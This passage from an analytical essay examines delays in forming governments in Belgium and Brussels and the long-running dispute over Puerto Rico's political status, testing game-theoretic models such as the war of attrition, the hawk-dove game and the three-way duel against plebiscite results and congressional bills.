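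These counts cannot show whether the parties were waiting for better conditions or for someone to give in. If every attempt had the same 62% chance of success, 98% of governments would form within four attempts, close to the actual figure. A constant chance of success fits the model, but it would fit equally well with a war of attrition in which parties concede at a constant rate. The theories differ on what delay achieves. If parties wait for favourable conditions, the governments they form should last longer than those they turned down would have, and forcing them to hurry should make governments shorter-lived. Merlo estimated in *Bargaining over Governments in a Stochastic Environment* that a strict deadline in postwar Italy would have shortened both the talks and the life of the resulting governments.

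Diermeier and colleagues estimate that governments take longest to form and fall soonest under the rules that Belgium had until 1995. Belgium then abolished the vote that a new government had to win and barred parliament from dismissing a government without electing a replacement. By these estimates, both changes were improvements, and the new rules should have made talks short, yet the 541 days of talks came afterwards. This suggests that the language divide and the two-thirds requirement mattered more than these rules, although one extreme case does not refute an average.

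### What explains the Belgian delay

The caretaker cabinet made the delay easier to bear. Both the war of attrition model and the theory of Diermeier and colleagues predict longer talks in that case, the latter because parties that lose little by waiting can be choosier. The length of the talks therefore does not help us choose between the two explanations. But a war of attrition also requires that holding out hurt the parties, and for most of the first year it hardly did. Party leaders kept their salaries, many remained ministers, and the state went on working.

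The settlement does not look like one side's surrender either. The Flemish parties got the electoral district split, but French speakers in six suburban municipalities kept the right to vote for Brussels candidates. The regions gained important powers, though fewer than the N-VA wanted. The N-VA held out longest on the Flemish side, and it did not concede, but it did not win either.

The parties' desire for a government that would last explains more of this. They had just seen the same dispute bring down Leterme's cabinet in five months. If they had formed another without settling it, they could have expected a similar collapse. Di Rupo's government stayed in office until the regular election of 2014. The wait used up more than a third of a four-year term, but a government that lasted two and a half years was still worth more to its members than one that collapsed after a few months.

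The model fits the Belgian case only loosely, however. In the model, the leading party picks its partners once, and that coalition always ends up governing. In Belgium, the deadlock ended when the largest partner was replaced. Better conditions had little to do with it, since the economic outlook was getting worse.

The last stage was closer to a war of attrition. On 21 November 2011, Di Rupo offered to resign as leader of the stalled budget talks. Investors were demanding much higher interest on Belgian debt, and on 25 November the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded it. The parties agreed on a budget the next day. Delay had suddenly become expensive, and nothing suggests that the coalition had become more durable that week. The match with a war of attrition was imperfect, however, because both sides made concessions in a budget that combined spending cuts with new taxes.

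### Brussels after the 2024 election

The Brussels region took even longer. It voted on 9 June 2024, and seven parties reached a deal 613 days later, on 12 February 2026. The ministers took their oath 615 days after the vote, compared with 541 days for Belgium by the same measure.

A Brussels government needed a majority in both language groups of the regional parliament (Euronews, 2026). The four Dutch-speaking parties in the final coalition held nine of the 17 seats in their group, so even the one with a single seat had a veto. Belga's *Brussels coalition talks resume as seven parties seek breakthrough* blamed the deadlock on one of the four, the Flemish liberal party Anders.

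Waiting harmed Brussels more than it had harmed Belgium in 2010. The region's deficit reached €1.6 billion in 2025 (Dethier, 2026, *Le gouvernement bruxellois tient son budget 2027*). The party Anders joined the talks in February 2026, and the parties then negotiated in seclusion for three days. Georges-Louis Bouchez, who led the talks, had said they would end only with a plan to balance the budget by 2029. The parties agreed on such a plan, and the chair of Anders said that Brussels would get "the real reform government it needs" (Belga, *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections*).

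If the other parties accepted that target because further delay would have hurt them too much, Anders won a war of attrition with two of the 89 seats. But they may have accepted it for other reasons. The French-speaking liberals, the largest party in the region, also wanted to cut the deficit, and by then every party could see that the region was running out of money. Comparing the target with the parties' demands from the summer of 2024 would show which of them had changed position.

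## The Puerto Rico status dispute: positions, votes and bills

Puerto Rico's dispute over its political status has lasted for generations, while the budget fights, filibusters and coalition talks lasted between a few days and a few years. The island has belonged to the United States since 1898, and Congress last changed its status in 1952. Puerto Ricans have voted on the question seven times since then.

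### The legal position

The United States acquired Puerto Rico from Spain after the war of 1898. Congress set up a civilian government there in 1900 and made Puerto Ricans US citizens in 1917. In 1950 it allowed them to write their own constitution, which it approved two years later. Since then the island has run its internal affairs as the Commonwealth of Puerto Rico. The Spanish name, *Estado Libre Asociado*, means "free associated state".

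The Territory Clause of the US Constitution lets Congress make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for territories. In *Political Status of Puerto Rico*, a background report for Congress, Garrett (2024) explains that Congress could change the island's status by ordinary law, regardless of how islanders voted or whether they voted at all. Congress may also leave the status unchanged.

Supporters of the commonwealth have long argued that the laws of 1950 to 1952 created a compact, which neither side can change without the other's consent. Their opponents reply that Congress only delegated powers to a territory and can take them back. Two events in 2016 favoured the opponents. The Supreme Court ruled that the island's power to prosecute crimes comes ultimately from Congress, and Congress gave an appointed board control over the island's finances.

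### The options

Statehood would give Puerto Ricans full voting rights in national elections and make them liable for federal income tax. Independence would make the island a separate country. Free association would also make it a separate country, but the United States might continue to provide some benefits and services under a negotiated agreement, as it does for Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia.

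The other two options are the present commonwealth and an "enhanced" commonwealth, which would combine US citizenship with more autonomy and exempt the island from the Territory Clause. The Justice Department concluded in 2017 that the enhanced version would be unconstitutional, and senior senators of both parties had told President Obama much the same in 2010. Congress is therefore unlikely to offer the version that commonwealth supporters like best.

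### The parties and their second choices

Puerto Rico's main parties divide over status rather than along Republican and Democratic lines. The New Progressive Party (PNP) wants statehood, the Popular Democratic Party (PPD) wants to keep or improve the commonwealth, and the Puerto Rican Independence Party (PIP) wants independence.

Parties formed since 2010 have mostly avoided this division. The Citizens' Victory Movement, which registered in 2020, wants an elected convention to work out the island's future and takes no side on the result. Project Dignity, a socially conservative party that registered the same year, has no official position on status. The Sovereign Union Movement did campaign for sovereignty in 2012, but it won no seats and soon disappeared. In 2024 the PIP and the Citizens' Victory Movement jointly backed Juan Dalmau for governor. Dalmau had 33% of the vote with 91% of precincts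 counted, according to ABC News' *National Election Results*, and was the first candidate from outside the two largest parties to come second.

Second choices matter because a voter who wants independence may still prefer the present status to statehood, which would be much harder to undo. The clearest evidence is the 2020 ballot, which asked only whether Congress should admit the island as a state immediately. Almost 593,000 people voted no. A no vote left the island a territory, so any independence supporters among them were choosing the status quo over statehood for the time being. The PIP made a similar calculation in early 2017, when it planned to take part in that year's plebiscite to try to defeat statehood.

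The vote totals from the 2012 plebiscite imply that at least 300,000 people who voted to keep the present commonwealth status also chose an alternative to it. The ballot asked voters whether they wanted to keep that status and then, whatever their answer, which alternative they preferred. Puerto Rico Report's *Certified Results of the November Plebiscite* gives 828,077 votes for keeping the present status, out of about 1.88 million people who took part, which leaves about 1.05 million who did not vote for it. Almost 500,000 people left the second question blank, so nearly 1.4 million answered it, over 300,000 more than the number who had not voted for the present status.

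Many of them probably chose free association. It won 33% of the valid votes in 2012, compared with 0.3% in 1998, when voters could choose "none of the above". The 2012 ballot called it a "sovereign free associated state". This closely resembles the commonwealth's Spanish name, so some voters may have thought it meant an improved commonwealth rather than a form of independence.

Statehood supporters' second choice is harder to infer. The PNP's representative in Washington, Jenniffer González, backed a 2022 bill that would have made voters choose between statehood, independence and free association. But the PNP expected statehood to win, so her support does not show that the party would prefer independence to the status quo.

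### Seven plebiscites

The table gives each option's share of valid votes and the turnout among registered voters. The island's government organised all seven votes, and none bound Congress. The 2024 figures are the certified results reported in the Puerto Rico Statehood Council's *Congress Must Act & Resolve Puerto Rico's Political Status* (2025). Published turnout figures for 2020 differ slightly.

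| Year | Result (%) | Turnout | Boycotts, and blank or spoiled ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Commonwealth 60.4, statehood 39.0, independence 0.6 | 66% | The main statehood party boycotted; 0.5% blank or spoiled |
| 1993 | Commonwealth 48.9, statehood 46.6, independence 4.5 | 74% | 0.6% blank or spoiled |
| 1998 | None of the above 50.5, statehood 46.6, independence 2.6, free association 0.3, commonwealth 0.1 | 71% | The PPD backed "none of the above"; 0.3% blank or spoiled |
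| 2012, first question | Keep the present status: no 54.0, yes 46.0 | 78% | 4% blank or spoiled |
| 2012, second question | Statehood 61.2, free association 33.3, independence 5.5 | 78% | About 27% blank, many in protest |
| 2017 | Statehood 97.1, independence or free association 1.5, present status 1.4 | 23% | The PPD and PIP boycotted |
| 2020 | Immediate statehood: yes 52.5, no 47.5 | 52–55% | 3% blank or spoiled |
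| 2024 | Statehood 58.6, free association 29.6, independence 11.8 | 64% | About 16% blank or spoiled in an early count |

Most arguments about these results concern which options were on the ballot. In 1998 the PPD objected to the ballot's description of the commonwealth and asked its supporters to choose "none of the above", which won. In 2012 the dispute was over blank answers to the second question. Statehood received 61% of valid votes but only about 45% of all ballots, and the new PPD governor and the island's legislature called the result "inconclusive".

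The 2017 ballot at first offered only statehood and "free association/independence", because the PNP government held that voters had already rejected the present status in 2012. The government wanted federal approval, which would have released $2.5 million that Congress had set aside for a plebiscite. The Justice Department refused in April because it did not accept that the 2012 vote justified leaving out the current status, and it found some of the wording potentially misleading. The government then added "current territorial status" to the ballot, under protest. Because the PIP regarded this option as colonial, it joined the PPD in boycotting the vote. Statehood won 97% of the vote, but only about 22% of registered voters chose it.

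The 2024 ballot again left out commonwealth status as an option. El Cronista's *El país de América Latina que puede fusionarse con Estados Unidos* reported that counting blank and spoiled ballots would have cut statehood's share in the early count from 56.8% to 47.7%. If the proportion of such ballots stayed the same, statehood's share of all ballots in the certified count was about 49%. Puerto Rico Report's *Puerto Rico 2024 Election Results Certified at Last*, from a website that favours statehood, objects that the ballot warned voters that blanks would not count. That is a good reason to exclude blanks when deciding which option won, but a weaker one for ignoring them when asking whether most voters want statehood, because commonwealth supporters had no option of their own to mark.

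Puerto Rico's elections commission also found that its counting machines had swapped the votes for independence and free association. Officials proposed correcting the database, but the parties could not agree. According to the Comisión Estatal de Elecciones de Puerto Rico's *Certificación de Desacuerdo* (2025), only the PNP's commissioner supported the plan. The PPD's commissioner wanted a recount of all the ballots, and the PIP's called direct changes to the database a dangerous precedent. The commission's acting head ordered a corrected result without changing the database. Early news reports of a record vote for independence had relied on the swapped figures.

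Support for statehood looks much steadier as a share of registered voters. It was about 26% in 1967, 34% in 1993, 33% in 1998, 35% in 2012, 22% in 2017, 28% in 2020 and, if the early proportion of blank ballots held, 31% in 2024. These shares are approximate, since voter rolls can include people who have moved away, and the boycotts lowered some of them. But they show no surge like the one in the official percentages, which rose from 47% in 1998 to 97% in 2017 and fell to 53% in 2020, mainly because the options and the boycotts changed.

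### The bills in Congress

In 1989 the leaders of the three parties jointly asked Congress for a plebiscite whose result it would respect. The House passed a bill in October 1990, but the Senate had been working on a much more detailed one, and the two chambers did not reconcile them. A new Senate bill failed in February 1991, when the Energy and Natural Resources Committee split 10 to 10. Later that year the PPD and PIP proposed adding guarantees to the island's constitution, including one that US citizenship would continue under any status. Voters rejected the guarantees by 54% to 46%.

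In March 1998 the House passed another plebiscite bill, 209 to 208. If neither statehood nor separate sovereignty won a majority, the island would have had to vote again at least every ten years. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Puerto Rico held its own plebiscite that December.

The next bill to pass the House was H.R. 2499, which proposed two stages of voting. Garrett (2011) explains in *Political Status of Puerto Rico*, an earlier report for Congress, that voters would first choose between the present status and "a different political status". If the present status won, the island's government could repeat the vote every eight years. If it lost, a second vote on the alternatives would follow. Supporters of the commonwealth would therefore have had to win every first-stage vote, because a single loss would have led to the second stage.

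House members amended the bill on the floor to add the commonwealth to the options in the second vote, which meant that voters could have rejected the present status in the first vote and restored it in the second. The House passed the amended bill by 223 to 169 on 29 April 2010. A Senate committee held a hearing three weeks later, where Governor Luis Fortuño, a statehood supporter, suggested that a single vote on all four options would now be enough. The Senate took no further action.

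The Puerto Rico Status Act, H.R. 8393, was a compromise between two groups of Democrats. Darren Soto had proposed a bill for statehood, and Nydia Velázquez had proposed an elected convention to consider the options. Their joint bill set a plebiscite for 5 November 2023 on independence, free association and statehood (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). If no option won a majority, the top two would go to a runoff the following March. The winning option would take effect without another vote in Congress, whereas the island's own plebiscites could not change its status without congressional approval.

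The House passed the bill by 233 to 191 on 15 December 2022, with President Biden's support. Less than three weeks remained in that Congress, and the Senate did not consider the bill. Republican Senator Roger Wicker had already proposed an alternative that put the commonwealth back on the ballot. Under his bill, if voters chose statehood, a federal agency would first study whether a "stable majority" supported it, and Congress would then vote on admission. Members reintroduced both bills in 2023, but neither had advanced by June 2024. Delgado (2026) reports in *Siete medidas del Senado han perseguido sin éxito convocar a un plebiscito* that by August 2026, seven Senate measures for a federal plebiscite had failed and the $2.5 million that Congress had set aside was still unspent.

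González became governor in 2025. The resident commissioner, the island's representative in Washington, was now Pablo José Hernández, the president of the PPD. On 10 June 2026 Hernández introduced H.R. 9246, largely a copy of the 2022 bill with the commonwealth added as a fourth option. El Nuevo Día's *Pablo José Hernández introduces bill for federal status plebiscite* (2026) gives the proposed date of the vote as 14 March 2027. Hernández would have preferred to leave the subject alone, but The San Juan Daily Star's *Status bill seeks to negotiate improvements to commonwealth status* reported that he filed the bill because González had announced plans to take a statehood bill to Washington.

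The bill divided the Democrats who had worked on the 2022 compromise. Velázquez and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected that it would let voters keep the island "as a colony" in the statement *Velázquez, Ocasio-Cortez Oppose Status Bill That Would Enshrine Puerto Rico's Colonial Condition* (Office of Rep. Nydia Velázquez, 2026). The Puerto Rico Statehood Council, an advocacy group, argued that choosing to remain a territory cannot resolve the status question, because a territory can always become a state or an independent nation later. Keeping those options open may be a reason for undecided voters to choose territorial status. Hernández introduced the bill with five cosponsors, and it went to the House Natural Resources Committee. Delgado (2026) reported in *Pablo José Hernández promueve su proyecto de plebiscito en sesión informativa* that Hernández was still looking for more support in July.

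The PNP meanwhile tried a direct request. Earlier governments had sent Congress plebiscite results, but on 16 October 2026 González signed a resolution formally asking for admission as a state. Jamaica Gleaner's *Puerto Rico governor formally requests US statehood* (2026) noted that the resolution does not itself change the island's status and that the Trump administration had not yet responded. Trump had previously spoken against admitting Puerto Rico (Figueroa Cancel, 2026, *Gobernadora firma resolución para pedir la estadidad para Puerto Rico*). In November, Delgado (2026) reported in *In 2027, Darren Soto will renew efforts to hold a federal referendum* that Soto would propose another plebiscite without the present status as an option.

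The House has passed a status bill four times, in 1990, 1998, 2010 and 2022, but none has passed the Senate, where such a bill needs 60 votes.

### Who pays for the delay

Puerto Rico's residents cannot vote for president in the general election and have no senators. Their resident commissioner can speak in the House and vote in its committees, but cannot vote on the final passage of bills. Supporters of statehood and independence both regard this as the main harm of the present status, and the harm continues for as long as the deadlock does.

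Delay harms many of Puerto Rico's poorest residents and saves money for those with higher incomes. Residents typically pay no federal income tax on what they earn on the island, but some federal programmes give them less than they would receive in a state. The largest gap is in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled and does not cover Puerto Rico. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may exclude the island. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2014 that the programme would have paid residents $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in 2011 if Puerto Rico had been a state. They received $24 million from a smaller programme instead. Statehood would also have raised their federal income tax for 2010 from about $20 million to more than $2.2 billion.

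The oversight board made remaining a territory less attractive. Congress created it in 2016 through a law called PROMESA, when the island's government could not pay its debts and had no access to bankruptcy. The law gave the island a way to restructure its debts, but it also lets the board reject the elected government's budgets and fiscal plans. That power hurts the PPD in particular, because it undermines the claim that the commonwealth governs itself. Under Hernández's bill, PROMESA would stop applying within two years if voters chose the commonwealth.

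In other respects the PPD loses less from delay than its rivals, since the status quo is close to what it wants. The PNP has to keep campaigning for change. In 2017 its government appointed a delegation to lobby Congress for statehood, and its legislators later took the 2024 results to Washington. Private groups also campaign for statehood. The Statehood Council commissioned a national survey in June 2026 and, in *2026 Midterm* (2026), urged voters in the states to press candidates on the issue. Hernández has criticised the island government's lobbying and would rather discuss supply chains and the electricity grid, according to his office's *Resident Commissioner Responds to Statehood Lobbying Efforts by the Puerto Rico Government*.

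The dispute is also useful to the parties. Their positions on status distinguish them from one another, and a final settlement would leave each needing a new purpose. A PNP leader who won statehood would no doubt accept that, but one who expects Congress to do nothing can still use the issue to mobilise supporters at every election.

Members of Congress lose very little by waiting. Puerto Ricans on the island cannot vote them out, although those who have moved to the states can. Admission would give the island two senators and, with 3.2 million people, about four representatives. Unless Congress enlarged the House, other states would lose those four seats. Garrett notes that members of both parties generally want a clear consensus among Puerto Ricans before changing the island's status, and the plebiscites have not produced one. Groups seeking a change can also find it difficult to get a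 meeting. In July 2026 several independence groups asked to meet Bruce Westerman, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles status bills. They had received no reply when Delgado (2026) reported the request in *Grupos independentistas quieren reunirse con el presidente del Comité de Recursos Naturales*.

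## Game models of the Puerto Rico dispute, tested against the record

Two articles by the legal scholar F. E. Guerra-Pujol use game theory to explain why Puerto Rico's status does not change. *Puerto Rico as a Critical Locality* (2008) compares the dispute to a three-person duel. *Insiders Versus Outsiders* (2010) calls it a "legislative war of attrition" and gives explicit payoffs, so readers can calculate how long the deadlock should have lasted according to the model.

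### A duel among three parties

A truel is a duel with three players. In *Survival of the fittest?*, Amengual and Toral describe a version in which each player has a fixed chance of hitting a target. At every turn, a randomly chosen survivor shoots at an opponent, until only one player is left.

In a three-way duel, the two strongest players usually fight each other, and the weakest has the best odds of surviving unless the players' abilities are dramatically different, according to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*. Suppose the players hit 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Each should aim at the stronger of the two opponents, so that the weaker one is left to face later. The best shooter therefore aims at the second best, and the other two aim at the best. The best shooter then survives 24% of the time, the second best 33% and the worst 43%.

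In Guerra-Pujol's 2008 version, the players are the three main parties, which favour statehood (the PNP), commonwealth (the PPD) and independence (the PIP). The order of play is random, and no single party can eliminate the other two.

Some of the record fits the prediction that the two weaker players turn against the strongest. PNP governments have organised six of the seven plebiscites, and the other two parties have often worked together against them. *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites* (Pantojas-García, 2026) recounts that PPD and pro-independence leaders went to court in 1998 to add "none of the above" to the ballot, and that option won. In 2017 both parties boycotted the vote.

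The weakest party has also survived. In 2024 the PPD finished behind the PIP in a governor's race for the first time. The PPD's president blamed the result on a protest vote against the PNP (The San Juan Daily Star, 2024).

But a truel normally ends quickly. With the numbers above, only one player is left after about four turns on average. If the model assumes that the parties can't eliminate one another, the game goes on forever whatever they do, so the impasse comes from that assumption.

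Guerra-Pujol adds loss aversion and path dependence. Suppose a loss-averse voter expects statehood to bring gains of 100 and losses of 60, and counts losses double. That voter will rate statehood 20 below the present status, and may rate independence below it too. The present status has an advantage over both because it is the point from which voters measure their losses.

The parties campaign as if voters think this way. Pantojas-García reports that the PNP warned voters that a "sovereign" commonwealth could mean losing US citizenship and federal benefits, and that both large parties say independence would lead to poverty. The PNP has also promised that under statehood the island would keep its own Olympic team, and Spanish as the main language of schools and government. Pantojas-García considers these promises unrealistic, but they would reassure voters who fear losing what they have.

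Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later ones harder. Puerto Ricans have been US citizens since 1917, and by 1998 most families depended on federal money of some kind. Independence would therefore put more at risk now than it would have a century ago. Loss aversion and path dependence could keep the status quo in place for generations even if no party were trying to outlast another, so they could replace the war-of-attrition explanation or add to it.

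### The 2010 model

Guerra-Pujol's 2010 article reduces the dispute to two sides, the PPD and the PNP, which then disagreed over H.R. 2499, the bill for a two-stage plebiscite. Each side chooses whether to fight (play "hawk") or back down (play "dove") without knowing what the other will do. Fighting lowers a side's payoff by c, whether or not it succeeds. A side that fights while the other backs down gets its preferred policy, worth v more than the status quo. If both fight, their efforts cancel out and nothing changes. Nothing changes if both back down, but then neither side loses c.

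The table shows Side 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Side 2 fights | Side 2 backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 fights | −c, −c | v − c, 0 |
| Side 1 backs down | 0, v − c | 0, 0 |

If v is greater than c, a side wants to fight an opponent that will back down, and to back down against one that will fight. There are therefore two equilibria in which one side always fights and the other always gives way. In a third, both sides choose at random. Let p be the probability that Side 2 fights. If Side 1 fights, it pays c for certain and wins v with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets

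v(1 − p) − c.

Backing down always gives it 0. Side 1 will leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which requires

p = (v − c)/v.

The same holds for Side 2. If the value of winning (v) is 10 and the cost of fighting (c) is 2, each side fights 80% of the time, and both fight in 64% of rounds. Guerra-Pujol concludes that higher stakes make fighting more likely and higher costs make it less likely, so one way to prevent wars of attrition is to raise the cost of fighting relative to the value of winning.

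Each side backs down with probability c/v, the same ratio as the concession rate in the basic game and for the same reason. But here a side that backs down can fight again in the next round, whereas conceding in the basic game ends the contest. The article treats "war of attrition" and "hawk-dove" as two names for one game, although only the war of attrition has a date of concession.

Guerra-Pujol sets aside the equilibria in which one side always gives way because real disputes like this one produce costly stalemates. That is a reasonable way to choose, but the stalemate can't then also count as evidence for the chosen equilibrium. The model also assumes that nobody wins when both sides fight, whereas in Maynard Smith's original hawk-dove game one of the two fighting animals wins at random. A draw is more realistic for a status campaign, but because the model assumes it, the model can explain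 how often both sides fight but not why neither wins when they do.

### Hawks and doves in a population

The 2010 article also has a population version, in which many individuals meet in random pairs. Each is a hawk or a dove, and those that do better leave more descendants. A rare dove does better among hawks because it avoids the losses from constant fighting, and a rare hawk does better among doves because it wins almost every time. The population settles where both types do equally well, and the share of hawks there is again (v − c)/v.

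In the 2010 model, hawks die out when the cost of fighting (c) exceeds the stake (v), so everyone backs down and the status quo lasts forever. Guerra-Pujol mistakenly writes that the population is still a mix of hawks and doves. If v is 10 and c is 12, a hawk loses 2 against a dove and 12 against another hawk, while a dove never loses anything. The formula then gives an impossible hawk share of −20%. The claim would be true of Maynard Smith's original game, where the share of hawks is v/c once the cost exceeds the stake.

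### Eighteen rounds without a winner

To apply the model to a long dispute, Guerra-Pujol assumes that the two sides play it repeatedly, ignore past losses, never run out of resources and can't negotiate. Under these assumptions the contest has no end, so the model does not predict when a side will give in. It does predict how often a round should produce a winner, which can be tested against the record.

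The article doesn't specify the length of a round. A four-year term between general elections is a natural choice, and 18 such terms passed between the island's constitution of 1952 and the elections of 2024. With a stake of 10 and a cost of 2, in 32% of rounds exactly one side fights and gets its way. The chance that this never happens in 18 rounds is 0.68¹⁸, or about 0.1%.

| Cost of fighting, if the stake is 10 | Each side fights | Both fight | One side prevails | Both back down | Average wait for a winner | No winner in 72 years |
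|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% | 102 years | 49% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 22 years | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 12.5 years | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 8 years | under 0.001% |
| 8 | 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 12.5 years | 0.1% |
| 9.8 | 2% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% | 102 years | 49% |

The deadlock would have had an even chance of lasting this long only if the cost of fighting were about 1/52 of the stake or about 98% of it. The higher cost doesn't match the island's politics, because both sides would back down in almost every round, and the parties have plainly kept fighting. The lower cost is possible if fighting takes very little from the parties.

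The model fits the record better if rounds are longer. If only the seven plebiscites count as rounds, the probability of a deadlock is 7% with a cost of 2, and 50% if the stake is about 20 times the cost. Even then, the model fits the record only if costs are much lower than the article's repeated phrase "costly and protracted" suggests.

The table also shows a problem with the advice to raise the cost of fighting. A higher cost makes it less likely that both sides fight, which is what the article means by a war of attrition, but the status quo also survives when both back down. Raising the cost from 2 to 5 makes a winner more likely, but raising it from 5 to 8 makes one less likely because both sides usually retreat. A change of status is most likely when the cost is exactly half the stake. Up to that point, raising the cost also increases each party's average spending per round, from 1.6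 at a cost of 2 to 2.5 at a cost of 5. Beyond that point, raising it reduces spending but prolongs the deadlock.

Guerra-Pujol sees H.R. 2499 as an endless game because it allowed a new vote every eight years as long as the present status kept winning. But the contest would have been lopsided, since commonwealth supporters would have had to keep winning. Even with a 70% chance of winning each vote, they would have had only a 17% chance of winning five in a row. In the 2010 model, by contrast, the two sides have equal chances in every round and a defeat is never final.

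A final victory matters most for statehood, because Congress has never let a state leave. The repeated game starts again after a win, with the same stake and costs, so it suits a dispute over an annual budget better than one over whether to become a state.

### The standard game applied to Puerto Rico

The basic war of attrition does have a date of concession. Two equal sides hold out for v/(2c) years on average, where v is how much more each side values winning than losing, and c is now the cost of waiting a year. If the average is 72 years, v must equal 144 years of waiting costs.

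One long deadlock doesn't establish the average length of such contests. If the true average were 24 years, about one contest in 20 would still last 72 years or more. Even with that average, the stake would be worth 48 years of waiting.

Each party must therefore lose very little by waiting compared with the value of the prize. The loss need not be zero, because a new status would bring benefits every year. For a party that discounts the future at 3% a year, a prize worth 144 years of losses from waiting corresponds to an annual benefit about 4.3 times the annual loss. Supporters of statehood may well value two senators and a vote for president that highly. But party leaders still hold office and campaign on the issue while it remains unresolved, so for them a near-zero loss from waiting is the simpler explanation. If they actually benefit from waiting, the dispute is not a war of attrition.

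The debt crisis offers a rough test, because the oversight board that Congress created in 2016 made the present status worse for the PPD in particular. The party has not conceded in the ten years since. But if the normal waiting time is 72 years and the crisis doubled the concession rate, the chance of no concession in a decade would still be 76%. If the crisis tripled the rate, the chance would be 66%, so the record is too short to count against the game in either case.

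### The model's assumptions and the record

The 2010 model gives both sides the same stake, although Guerra-Pujol lists unequal stakes first among the questions left for future research. The article distinguishes "hard" players, who want statehood or independence, from a "soft" player, the PPD, which wants a more modest change. If winning is worth 20 to the PNP and 4 to the PPD, and each loses 2 by fighting, the PPD must fight 90% of the time to keep the PNP indifferent, while the PNP fights 50% of the time. The PPD would then prevail in 45% of rounds and the PNP in 5%. The odd result, as in the basic game, is that the side that cares less wins more often. In practice, neither party has got the status it wants.

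The assumption that both sides prefer change to the status quo has some support. In 2012, 54% of voters rejected the present status. Pierluisi (2013), then president of the PNP, took this as proof in *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee that a solid majority wanted to stop being a territory. Murkowski (2013), the committee's senior Republican, drew the same conclusion in *Opening Statement* at that hearing.

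But a party can want change and still prefer the status quo to the change the other side wants. According to Pantojas-García, the PPD's leaders asked their supporters in 2012 to vote for keeping the present status and to leave the question about alternatives blank. Guerra-Pujol concedes in a footnote that many members of the PPD and the PIP see statehood as a greater evil than the status quo.

The footnote undermines the model more than the article acknowledges. The payoff table gives a side 0 both when the status quo survives and when its rival wins, so losing does no harm beyond the missed prize. Suppose instead that a rival's victory leaves a side worse off than the status quo by an amount d. Backing down against a side that fights now yields −d, and the probability of fighting becomes

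p = (v − c)/(v − d).

With a stake of 10, a cost of 2 and d equal to 1, each side fights 89% of the time, and the chance of no winner in 18 rounds rises from 0.1% to 2%. If d is 1.9, that chance is 64%. Once d exceeds 2, backing down against an opponent who fights does more harm than fighting, so both sides fight in every round and the deadlock is permanent.

This small change fits the record much better than the original payoffs do. It also makes the policy advice work in some cases. If d is 3, raising the cost of fighting from 2 to 4 would give each side a reason to back down sometimes, and one side would prevail in about 24% of rounds. But as long as both sides always fight, they are blocking each other because each prefers the present status to a win for its rival, not waiting for the other to concede.

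The article also rules out compromise. Status is harder to divide than a budget, because an island can't be half a state. But politicians have agreed on how to choose a status. The three party leaders jointly requested a plebiscite in 1989, and two rival groups in the House merged their bills in 2022. According to Pantojas-García, the independence party's leader was very pleased with the definition of independence that came out of the Senate hearings of 1989 and 1990. These agreements all failed in Congress, which is not a player in the 2010 model.

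Two plebiscites show why the omission matters. In 1967 the main statehood party boycotted the vote and commonwealth won easily. Pantojas-García writes that President Johnson did not follow through on President Kennedy's promise to let the commonwealth develop further. In 2017 the PPD and PIP stayed away, and statehood won 97% of the vote. If a boycott counts as backing down, the winning side should have gotten its preferred status each time, but it never did.

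A boycott might instead be a way of fighting, because it makes the result easier for Congress to ignore. The model has no rule for classifying boycotts. A researcher who counts every boycott followed by inaction as fighting will always find that both sides fought.

### What the author leaves open

Guerra-Pujol acknowledges other simplifications. The stake and the cost of fighting might change over time, and a side that wins one round might be stronger in the next. A student pointed out that backing down could damage a side's reputation and weaken it later, which would make the payoff from backing down negative. This damage would work like d in the example above and make both sides fight more often.

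A colleague suggested a "peace dividend", g, that each side would gain when both back down. The probability of fighting would then fall to (v − g − c)/(v − g). With a stake (v) of 10, a cost (c) of 2 and a dividend of 4, it would be 67% instead of 80%. A winner would emerge in 44% of rounds, so the sides would fight less but settle the question sooner.

Twenty-two years earlier, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson had answered part of the question about changing stakes and costs. In their version of the war of attrition, the contest ends when someone concedes, so applying it to Puerto Rico would have produced a prediction about when that would happen.

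### An explanation that starts with Congress

A rival explanation is that Congress decides the island's status, and the senators needed to pass a bill prefer no change, or at least don't want to vote for one. Under this explanation, some of the island's parties also rank the status quo second, so they would rather block a bill than let an option they like less win.

As with most other bills, the pivotal voters on a Puerto Rico status bill include the president and the senator who supplies the 60th vote. LSE's *The end of colonialism in Puerto Rico* (2017) observed that Congress had endorsed none of the island's first four plebiscites, although only Congress could settle its status.

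Leaving out Congress makes the parties' efforts look more decisive than they are. Suppose one side wins the contest on the island in 32% of four-year rounds, as in the earlier example, but Congress grants what it wants only one time in 20. The status then changes in 1.6% of rounds, and the chance of no change in 18 rounds is 75% instead of 0.1%. The parties also have less to fight for, because winning the contest for a prize worth 10 now brings only 0.5 on average, so they will fight only if fighting costs less than that.

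The Senate has shown little interest in Puerto Rico's status. Delgado reports that the responsible committee has held no public hearing on it since 1 August 2013 (*Trece años de indiferencia del Senado estadounidense en torno al debate*, 2026). The committee did hold a hearing on the US territories in June 2026, where its senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, questioned Governor Jenniffer González about the electricity grid (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Heinrich Grills Governor of Puerto Rico*, 2026).

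The committee's chair, Mike Lee, is a staunch opponent of statehood, according to El Nuevo Día's *Selection of congressional committee chairmen to address key issues for Puerto Rico*. Lindsey Graham, a long-serving Republican senator who died in July 2026, also opposed it (Delgado 2026, *Senator Lindsey Graham opposed Puerto Rico statehood*). Heinrich has sponsored status bills but has doubts about raising the subject now, according to El Nuevo Día's *Senator Martin Heinrich questions "whether this is the right Congress and administration"*.

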